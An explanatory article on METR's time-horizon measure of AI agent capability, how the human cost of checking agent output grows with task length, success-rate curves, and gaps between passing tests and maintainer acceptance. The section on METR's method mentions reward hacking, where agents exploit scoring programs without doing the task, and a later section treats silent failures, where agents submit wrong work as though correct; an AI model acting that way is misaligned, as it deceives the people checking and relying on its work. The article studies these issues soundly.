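# How the cost of checking AI work grows with task length, and what 50 percent time horizons show

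## What a time horizon measures and what checking involves

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability by task length. It is the number of hours a skilled human would need for a task on which researchers predict the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and its chart of rising horizons is now one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. In November 2026, press accounts of METR's latest results reported horizons of about one working week for the leading models.

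Suppose a firm gives a week-long task to a model whose 50 percent horizon is one week. The output is as likely to be wrong as right, and the firm can only find out which by having someone check it. If checking takes an hour, a model that fails half the time is still well worth using, because the firm can throw away a bad output and try again. If checking takes four days, the firm saves very little time even when the output is right. So how useful a long horizon is in practice depends heavily on how checking time grows as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks, and METR's horizons do not include that time.

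### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A mid-length task, writing a script to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. Making a program that simulates trades run thirty times faster takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. A program scores the output of every task, and no human reads it.

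METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the length is four hours, while the ordinary average would be five. For 21 of the original tasks, the researchers had no usable human times, so they estimated the lengths.

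Next, an AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands and use tools, attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now makes six, according to its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers count each run as a success or a failure. If a task yields a graded score, they set the pass mark at a human level of performance. For the eight-hour machine-learning problems, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

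Even tasks scored by a program need some human checking, because some agents reach the pass mark by exploiting the program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. Fully evaluating one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

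The last step turns the successes and failures into one number. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that the researchers choose, for each agent separately, to match its record as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks lengthen. With natural logarithms the same formula has a handier form in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

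$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, has a 50 percent horizon of 110 minutes in the paper. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. If the factor is five, the odds of success are 4 to 1 at a fifth of the horizon, so 5^β = 4 and *β* is about 0.86. On a 55-minute task, half the horizon, the odds are then 2^0.86, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a 64 percent chance of success. On an eight-hour task, the odds drop to about 0.28 to 1, a 22 percent chance. Because the curve falls slowly, a model can succeed on a fair number of tasks well beyond its horizon and fail on plenty well inside it.

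Because the horizon is read from a fitted curve, it can seem inconsistent with the raw results. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on roughly 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours long. It had solved no tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The formula also uses the logarithm of human time, so it treats every tenfold increase as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes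 to five hours. This is fairly reassuring for tasks that take hours or days, since the flat stretch lies below that range.

The human times are less reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's whole calculation. Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

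The effort of checking an output depends most on whether someone has already built a way to score it. METR's staff do this hard part before the agent starts, when they write and debug the scoring program, so judging one more output takes very little effort. Few employers have such a program for checking a week of somebody's work.

### What the number does not mean

A horizon of 40 hours describes the difficulty of a task in human working time, not how long the AI runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This speed does not by itself reduce the checking, because an agent that produces a week's worth of code in an afternoon leaves its reviewer with just as much code to check.

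The horizon also does not measure the share of jobs a model can do, because METR chose self-contained, well-specified tasks with clear criteria for success, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note on common misreadings of its measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use, where the model works from what is on a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, a task's length is an imperfect guide to whether a model will succeed. On a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should track the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. The METR note does not explain why.

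The human in the definition is also new to the project. METR's test-takers see roughly the same instructions as the agent and know nothing else about the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues examined a small set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a 40-hour task on METR's scale would take a maintainer between two and eight hours. The sample is small and the ratio surely varies between codebases, but it affects checking because the reviewer is often the maintainer.

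### Current values

In March 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about one hour, and Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that by early 2026 it was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 to 131 days.

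METR's latest results, from 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on the public models. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

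That account is second-hand and omits the success rate, though METR's headline horizon is the 50 percent one. The growth rate fits the earlier numbers. A rise from one hour in March 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 is 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months. The 40-hour figure is less certain than the growth rate, because Faisal also reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and METR warned in May that its previous suite could not give reliable values above 16 hours.

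### Verification cost and how it grows

METR says that a 50 percent time horizon does not mean people can hand over every task shorter than the horizon to AI. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. To estimate a productivity gain from a horizon, researchers would have to record how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing parts of the job themselves. Of these, checking time could grow the most as tasks get longer.

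Verification cost, written V(*t*), is the number of human hours needed to decide, to a fixed standard, whether the output of a task of length *t* is acceptable. It excludes time spent repairing a bad output or starting again. The standard has to be fixed because a reviewer can make checking as quick as they like by letting more errors through. Two figures for V(*t*) are comparable only if both reviewers would miss about the same share of bad outputs.

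Checking time also depends on how the output fails. A program that crashes on opening takes a minute to reject. A silent failure, a wrong output that looks finished and correct until someone examines it, can take nearly as long to reject as a good output takes to approve. Approval generally takes longer than rejection because a reviewer can stop at the first serious fault but has to check everything before concluding that there is none.

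The checking ratio, *r* = V(t)/t, is the time needed to check a task divided by the task's length. If a ten-hour task takes one hour to check, *r* is 0.1. The ratio depends on whose hours are used for the task's length. Suppose a task would take a contractor 40 hours and a maintainer eight, and the maintainer spends four hours checking the AI's version. On METR's scale, which uses the contractor's hours, the ratio is 0.1. Using the maintainer's own hours, it is 0.5, so checking takes half the time that delegation was meant to save.

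To describe growth, the simplest assumption is a power law:

$$V(t) = a\,t^{\,b}$$

The constant *a* is the time, in hours, it takes to check a one-hour task, and *b* is the growth exponent. The checking ratio, a·t^(b−1), rises with task length if *b* is above 1, falls if *b* is below 1, and stays constant if *b* is exactly 1. The table assumes that a one-hour task takes six minutes to check, so *a* is 0.1. It shows checking time under three values of *b* as tasks lengthen to a working week and then to a month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 working hours. The checking ratio is in brackets.

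| Task length | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 minutes (10%) | 6 minutes (10%) | 6 minutes (10%) |
| 40 hours | 1.9 hours (5%) | 4 hours (10%) | 25 hours (63%) |
| 167 hours | 6 hours (4%) | 17 hours (10%) | 216 hours (129%) |

The three cases are indistinguishable on a one-hour task. On a month-long task, checking takes less than a day in one case and longer than the work itself in another. When *b* is 1.5, checking takes longer than the work once a task exceeds 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The exponent also determines how fast checking time grows as models improve. Each time the horizon doubles, the hours needed to check a task at the horizon increase by a factor of 1.7, 2 or 2.8, depending on the case.

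Checking a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems takes a thousand times as long as checking one, so the exponent for that kind of job is 1 almost by definition. But METR does not count it as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do it side by side in an hour. Its long tasks are coherent pieces of work that nobody can easily split, like debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts. For such work the exponent could be above or below 1. A bug that takes a week to find may need only a three-line correction that a colleague confirms in minutes, which would suggest an exponent below 1. However, METR expects that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes more labour. This points towards an exponent above 1, though it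 is an expert's guess with no measurement behind it, and it concerns help during the task more than a final check.

### The parts of checking

Checking involves several activities, and the effort they take may grow at different rates as tasks get longer. Suppose an online shop asks an AI to rewrite the part of its software that calculates tax and delivery charges, a job that would take a contractor a week.

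The reviewer first has to understand the request, including requirements nobody wrote down, such as how to treat refunds on orders placed before a tax rate changed. The person who made the request already knows most of this, but an outside reviewer might need half a day to learn it, whether the output is good or bad. The time this takes probably grows slowly with task length, although a longer task leaves more unstated and more questions for the AI to settle on its own.

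The time it takes to read the output depends on its length, and hours of work are only a rough guide to that. The bug hunt ends in three lines, while the tax rewrite may run to several thousand.

The next step is to test the new code by running it on sample orders and comparing the charges with known correct ones. V(t) does not include computer time, so the running time of an overnight test does not increase it. It does include the time people spend choosing the orders, working out the correct charges and finding out why a test failed. A good set of tests can be reused on the next attempt, so testing is the easiest part of checking to spread over many outputs.

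Checking how the parts interact could take disproportionately more work as a project grows. The tax and refund calculations may each be right but round fractions of a penny differently, so that the monthly accounts don't balance. A reviewer finds this only by considering them together. Ten components form 45 pairs and forty form 780, so four times as many components means about seventeen times as many pairs. But good design keeps most components from affecting one another, and no reviewer goes through every pair, so growth with the square of the number of components is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

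The final step is acceptance, when the person responsible for the work decides to use an output as it stands. They must weigh any remaining doubt against the harm a mistake would do. The amount of deliberation this takes depends more on the stakes than on the length of the task. A one-hour change to a payment system can need more deliberation than a month's work on an internal report.

If the parts grow at different rates, no single exponent describes their sum at every length, and the fastest-growing part eventually makes up most of the total. Suppose a one-hour task takes six minutes to check, of which five grow in proportion to task length and one, spent on interactions, grows with the square. A 40-hour task then takes 30 hours to check, almost 27 of them spent on interactions. A researcher who studied only tasks of around one hour would measure an exponent of about 1.2 and predict a little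 over seven hours for the 40-hour task.

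## What a 50 percent success rate says about reliability

METR's headline horizons are for a 50 percent success rate, which could mean that a model given any one task at the horizon ten times succeeds about five times. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. Both would give the same horizon, because METR's fitted curve depends only on the overall share of successes at each task length.

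METR can tell the two readings apart because it runs each task several times. If every task were a coin flip, six runs of one task would all end the same way only about 3 percent of the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. About two-thirds of the tasks gave the same result on every run, which is much closer to the second reading than to the first.

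The same holds for other models. In the data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, Fithian found that a system's runs on a task all had the same result in 83 percent of cases. Some agreement is unavoidable, since nearly every run succeeds on a very easy task and fails on one that is far too hard. But if the runs were independent and a system's chance of success depended only on the task's length, they would all agree in about 60 percent of cases.

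Six successes in a row do not prove that a task is safe to hand over. A model with a 90 percent chance of success on a task will succeed six times in a row about half the time, and even a model with a 61 percent chance will do so about one time in twenty. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks, but it would probably fail some of those at least once in a hundred runs.

### Why predictable failures are easier to handle

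Suppose a firm has 90 two-hour tasks: 30 that GPT-5 nearly always gets right, 30 that it gets right about half the time, and 30 that it almost never gets right. Each output takes half an hour to check. If staff don't know which tasks are which, they spend 45 hours checking all the outputs and end up with about 45 good ones. Once they learn to tell the tasks apart, they can do the 30 that GPT-5 almost never gets right themselves, which saves 15 hours of checking. They can also check only a quick sample of the 30 it nearly always gets right. If GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of success on every task, experience with the model would not help staff reduce their checking.

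Retrying works well when each attempt at a task has a 50 percent chance of success, because four attempts produce at least one success 94 percent of the time. With GPT-5's mixture of success rates across tasks, four attempts at each task would complete about 65 percent of the tasks, and no number of attempts would complete more than two-thirds. Retrying also requires checking every attempt until one passes, so it suits work that is quick to check.

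The kind of work partly predicts whether a model will succeed at a task. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on the publicly available tasks that the older model did not always solve. The success rate rose from zero to 100 percent on one machine-learning problem and from 25 to 100 percent on another, while both models failed every attempt at one research task. Opus 4.6 seems especially good at optimisation, where the aim is to improve a measurable score. A user could learn that within a few weeks, but the knowledge would soon be out of date. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes, and users who had learned not to give these machine-learning problems to the old model would have been wrong to assume that the new one would fail at them too.

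### The 80 and 99 percent horizons

A user who needs more than even odds can look at the 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 |
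| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

The two GPT-5 values come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running series of notes on LessWrong. The values for the two Opus models are less certain. METR's 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20 hours. One of METR's researchers gave the 42-minute figure in an online discussion, for what he thought was Opus 4.5.

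An 80 percent horizon can mean the length at which a model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or a task picked at random at that length. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, separates the two. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance on the average task, or odds of 4 to 1, and that its odds are eight times worse on half of the tasks and eight times better on the other half. It then succeeds on 33 percent of the harder tasks and 97 percent of the easier ones, or 65 percent overall. If its odds on the average task are even, the same spread gives 11 and 89 percent, which average 50. The 50 percent horizon is therefore the same under both definitions, but the 80 percent horizon can differ widely. In the reanalysis, the model with METR's 42-minute figure has an 80 percent horizon of 110 minutes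 on average tasks and five minutes on random ones.

For a firm that hands AI whatever work comes in, the relevant measure is success on a random task. METR's researchers agreed, but said their method already comes close to measuring this, because each curve is fitted to all the tasks at a given length, hard and easy. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to the one in the reanalysis, but his 80 percent horizons were about twice as long as METR's, rather than many times shorter. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. That seems likely to explain much of the gap, but it still leaves the 80 percent horizon uncertain by at least a factor of two.

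METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. In its January 2026 note, METR said it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than the roughly 170 in its entire suite at the time. That figure is reasonable because a model has to complete roughly 300 tasks without a failure before a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2 percent of them were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero.

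### How success falls off as tasks get longer

Without direct measurements, the only way to get a 99 percent horizon is to assume a shape for the curve. The simplest proposal is from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, treats a task as a long series of steps, all of which have to go right. If the agent has the same chance *s* of getting through each hour of human work, its chance of getting through *t* hours is *s* multiplied by itself *t* times. At the 50 percent horizon *h* that chance is one half, so *s* must be 2^(−1/h), and therefore

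$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, with *h* as the half-life. The chance of failing in the next hour, which statisticians call the hazard, is constant. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

Solving for *t* gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as t = h·log₂(1/p). The 80 percent horizon is 0.32*h* and the 99 percent horizon is about *h*/69. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. A factor of 69 is about six doublings. Using METR's earlier doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated that 99 percent horizons would trail 50 percent ones by about four years. At the 131-day doubling time that METR now estimates for models since 2023, the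 lag is a little over two years.

Ord judged by eye that this curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He also noticed that it does not fit the results of METR's human testers. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would succeed on 6 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. People may be better than AI at catching their own mistakes, although pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

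Gus Hamilton then tested the assumption by letting the hazard change as a task goes on:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. With a κ of 0.6, it is 40 percent as high after ten hours as after one. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and in February 2026 Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his constant-hazard model was probably wrong. The AI values cluster around 0.6 and have hardly changed as models improved, while the human value is about 0.37. A person with the same 50 percent horizon as an AI would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

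The table compares both formulas with METR's logistic curve for a model with a 40-hour horizon. The values for METR's curve are based on the assumption that the model's 80 percent horizon is one-fifth as long as its 50 percent horizon.

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80 percent horizon | 13 hours (0.32*h*) | 6 hours (0.15*h*) | 8 hours (0.2*h*) |
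| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply, but more reliable on long ones. On a task four times the horizon, close to a month of work, it succeeds one time in five instead of one in sixteen. METR's curve is similar to the falling-hazard curve up to that length, and the two fit the data about equally well, though METR's fits slightly better according to Ord. In METR's tests on tasks left out of the fitting, the falling-hazard curve predicted results about as well as most versions of METR's own curve.

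Estimates of the 99 percent horizon vary too much to be used for planning work. They differ by a factor of six in the table, and Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20 for the curves Hamilton fitted. METR's formula also gives very different answers depending on its slope. For Opus 4.6, whose 50 percent horizon is ten times its 80 percent horizon, the formula implies a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds, while a constant hazard rate would imply ten minutes.

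Hamilton's result also doesn't show that an agent becomes steadier as it works. METR records whether a run succeeded, and the hazard is inferred by comparing tasks of different lengths. As Ord pointed out in his first paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and half have one of 160 hours. Overall success is then 45 percent on 40-hour tasks and 25 percent on 160-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 45 percent at 40 hours would give only 4 percent at 160. GPT-5's three groups of tasks suggest that differences between tasks explain at least a large part of Hamilton's result. If so, an agent that is 30 hours into a 40-hour task is not necessarily less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

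### The case for the 50 percent figure

The 50 percent horizon is the easiest point on the curve to measure. Success rates change fastest with task length there, so an error in the success rate shifts the estimated horizon least. With the slope used in the table, an error of one percentage point moves the 50 percent horizon by about 5 percent and the 80 percent horizon by 7 or 8 percent. Mistaking a success rate of 98 percent for 99 percent more than doubles the estimated 99 percent horizon.

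This advantage depends on having enough tasks on both sides of the horizon, and METR has been running out of long tasks for recent models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31. For Opus 4.6, Cotra reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even so, when METR tried a range of reasonable curves on that model, the 50 percent horizon varied less than the 80 percent horizon, by a factor of about 1.5 compared with two.

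The other argument for using the 50 percent figure is that the choice of success rate does not affect the trend. In METR's original data, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213. METR still describes the two trends as very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. If that is right, the 50 percent trend also shows how fast the tasks AI can do reliably are getting longer, although AI reaches any given length later at higher success rates.

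In the 2026 data, the 50 percent horizon grew twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, models released about a year apart, while the 80 percent horizon grew less than fivefold. Much of the difference appears to come from the way METR fits its curve. The logistic formula gives very short tasks almost no chance of failure, so when a strong model fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve, which lengthens the 50 percent horizon and shortens the 80 percent one. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

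Errors in the human times also inflate the ratio between the two horizons. After a rough correction for them, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 are 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six instead of ten. METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which makes the ratio the same for every model. With the same correction, that ratio was about five, and this version predicted unseen tasks better than any other curve METR tried. Fithian likewise found that a shared slope beat separate ones on 11 of 12 measures. If the ratio had really been growing from model to model, separate slopes should have predicted better.

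A later model's results also suggest that the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has not kept widening. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of three hours and six minutes, 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6. METR added the two models to its chart less than three months apart. The 50 percent horizon for Mythos is uncertain because, on the day METR added the model, it began warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. If the 50 percent horizon were 16 hours, it would be about five times the 80 percent horizon.

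The trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons have probably stayed close to parallel, but this is weaker support than it looks. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80 percent horizon is not measured independently of the 50 percent one, and results on long, difficult tasks can change it. The evidence also covers only tasks that a program scores, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports far shorter 80 percent horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google. For METR's kind of task, a reasonable rule is that the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent one and reaches any given length about ten months later. By this rule, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would complete a task that takes a person eight hours about four times out of five.

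### Silent and reported failures

Neither horizon shows how the agent fails. METR scores a run as a failure both when the agent stops and says it could not finish and when it submits a wrong answer as though it were right, although these are very different for the person checking the work.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 50 of 100 week-long tasks, and each output takes four hours to check. The first agent reports every failure, so its user spends 200 hours checking the other 50 outputs, all of which are good. After a few months of finding only good outputs, the user could safely check just a sample. The second agent fails silently, so its user has 100 outputs that look finished and needs 400 hours to check them. If the user misses one bad output in ten, five get through along with the 50 good ones, and one in eleven of the outputs in use is wrong.

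Real agents fall somewhere between the two. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and a share *q* of its failures are silent, the share of its finished-looking outputs that are actually good is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If an agent succeeds on 50 percent of tasks and reports none of its failures, 50 percent of the work it presents as finished is correct. That share rises to 91 percent if one failure in ten goes unreported, and to 99 percent if one in a hundred does. An agent that succeeds half the time and reports nine failures in ten therefore delivers more dependable work than one that succeeds 80 percent of the time and never reports a failure. It completes fewer tasks, but its user knows about most of the ones left to do. A user who can predict which tasks an agent will fail on gets much the same benefit without running them.

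Better reporting can also lower a model's measured horizon. Suppose the silent agent starts giving up whenever it has serious doubts. It now withholds 45 of its 50 bad outputs, but also abandons 10 tasks it would have got right. Its success rate drops from 50 to 40 percent, so METR's method would give it a shorter horizon. But its user now spends 180 hours checking to get 40 good outputs, or four and a half hours per good output, down from eight.

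## Passing a benchmark and being accepted at work

METR's success rates come from scoring by a program. At work, an output succeeds when the person responsible accepts it, and that person usually wants things a program can't test. A model can therefore succeed much less often at work than on a benchmark, even if the tasks are equally long and hard.

A software test covers only behaviour that somebody thought to specify. METR asked an AI agent to add a function to a large public code library. The function had to cut out a stretch of text without splitting an emoji, and the library's programmers had written 26 tests for it. Their own version is short and doesn't check whether its inputs are valid. The agent's version adds three such checks and a helper function. Tests that compare outputs don't show whether the checks belong there, which depends on a convention the request did not mention.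 They also don't show whether the helper function duplicates something elsewhere in the library. If it does, somebody will have to maintain both copies.

Acceptance is also harder than passing a benchmark because an output has to meet every requirement. Suppose a reviewer has five requirements, and an agent meets each one 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. It meets all five only 17 percent of the time. If a test suite covers just one of the five, the agent scores 70 percent on the benchmark. When the agent improves to 90 percent on each requirement, its benchmark score rises by 20 points, while its acceptance rate rises by 42 points to 59 percent. Real faults tend to occur together, which weakens the effect, but the acceptance rate can still stay low for a long time and then rise quickly as benchmark scores climb.

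### Tests and human review of the same code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two kinds of check. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into the code, had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the maintainers' tests. Its code passed those tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

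METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged whether the project could use them without substantial extra work. It could use none of them, although four had passed all of the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. In one of the four, the core function was wrong and the maintainers' tests had not detected the error.

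METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the four submissions that passed, a third of the time the maintainers took to do the work from scratch. The average across all 15 submissions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. On these estimates, even the failed submissions were worth repairing. But METR calls the estimates very rough, and its reviewers could compare each submission with the maintainers' finished version, which nobody has when the work is new. Repair time must also be added to V(*t*), the time needed to find the faults.

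Four submissions are too few to show that maintainers never accept code like this. If they accepted a third of what passes the tests, four rejections in a row would happen about one time in five. METR points out that the two projects have unusually strict standards because hundreds of people contribute to them.

In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite its results, according to The Decoder. METR recruited four maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

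The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore treats 68 percent as a perfect score, so if maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, it reports 50 percent. Maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Even after the adjustment, the acceptance rate is only roughly half.

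Many of the human changes fell just short, with maintainers rating about 85 percent of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. Fussiness over details could explain that, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between the models' test results and maintainers' judgments. When METR lowered the pass mark to four-fifths of the way, the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

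Some of the conditions favoured the AI code and others the human code. METR helped the AI by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault that all four test-passing submissions had in the 2025 comparison. The human code had the advantage of having already been through review once, and a maintainer might recognise it. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work.

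Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written by the project's standards. Code quality improved over successive Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but that understates its progress, because many of its failures were only of quality, while the older model had failed the tests.

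Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that some tests were written to confirm one particular change and so reject other valid solutions. To check for this, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The maintainers would have accepted a solution to only one of the 27 problems, so overly strict tests explain little of the difference in this sample.

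It is less certain whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counts only models that were the best available at release.

These tasks also don't show how acceptance changes with task length. The human changes in the March sample averaged about 17 lines of code, while those in the 2025 comparison averaged over 500. The larger changes did worse, but METR also held them to a stricter standard, so their size may not be the reason.

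### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Both companies have published data on how often AI agents complete work that their own staff assign. In OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at what the researcher requested. OpenAI measures task length by the estimated time a human would take, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. A human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

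OpenAI updated the method for its 18 November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For comparison, the last column applies METR's formula to a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and an 80 percent horizon of eight hours.

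| Estimated human time | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | METR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 91% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 84% |

Agents at OpenAI succeeded at most about half as often as the formula predicts. Three days after OpenAI's post, Naam, a technology writer, expressed the gap as a difference in time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. He put the horizon at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, whose figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

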